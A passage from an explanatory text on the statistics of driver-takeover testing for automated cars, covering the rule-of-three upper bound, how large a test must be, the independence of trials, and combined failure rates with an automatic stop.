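If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

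upper bound = 3/n

With 300 drivers, the bound is 1%, so the car just passes. The result does not show that the failure rate is zero, or even below 0.5%. With only 30 drivers and no failures, the bound would be about 10%.

If one of the 300 drivers had failed, the bound would have been about 1.6%, and the car would not have passed. The test can therefore reject a good design. A car with a true failure rate of 0.2%, well within the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The manufacturer can improve its chances by planning a larger test that allows some failures.

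| Failures allowed | Drivers needed | Chance that a car with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The manufacturer has to choose a row before the test begins. If it could keep adding drivers until the result looked good, a bad car would have several chances to pass.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty drivers who each take over ten times provide weaker evidence than 300 drivers who each take over once, because one person's results tend to be similar and only each driver's first takeover is a surprise. The bound also applies only to drivers and situations like those in the test, so 300 successes on a dry road in daylight would not show how often drivers would succeed at night in the rain.

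The manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 drivers without a failure to show that the failure rate is within the 0.1% limit that Sherry and Bashatah propose. Testing the automatic stop separately could reduce the number of trials needed to cover drivers who do not respond. If at most 1% of drivers fail to respond, and the automatic stop fails in at most 1% of those cases, both fail in at most 1 in 10,000 requests. About 300 trials of each without a failure could support the two 1% figures, although with less than 95% confidence that both hold. The calculation does not cover a driver who takes over promptly and then steers into another car, because the automatic stop does not begin once the driver has switched the system off.
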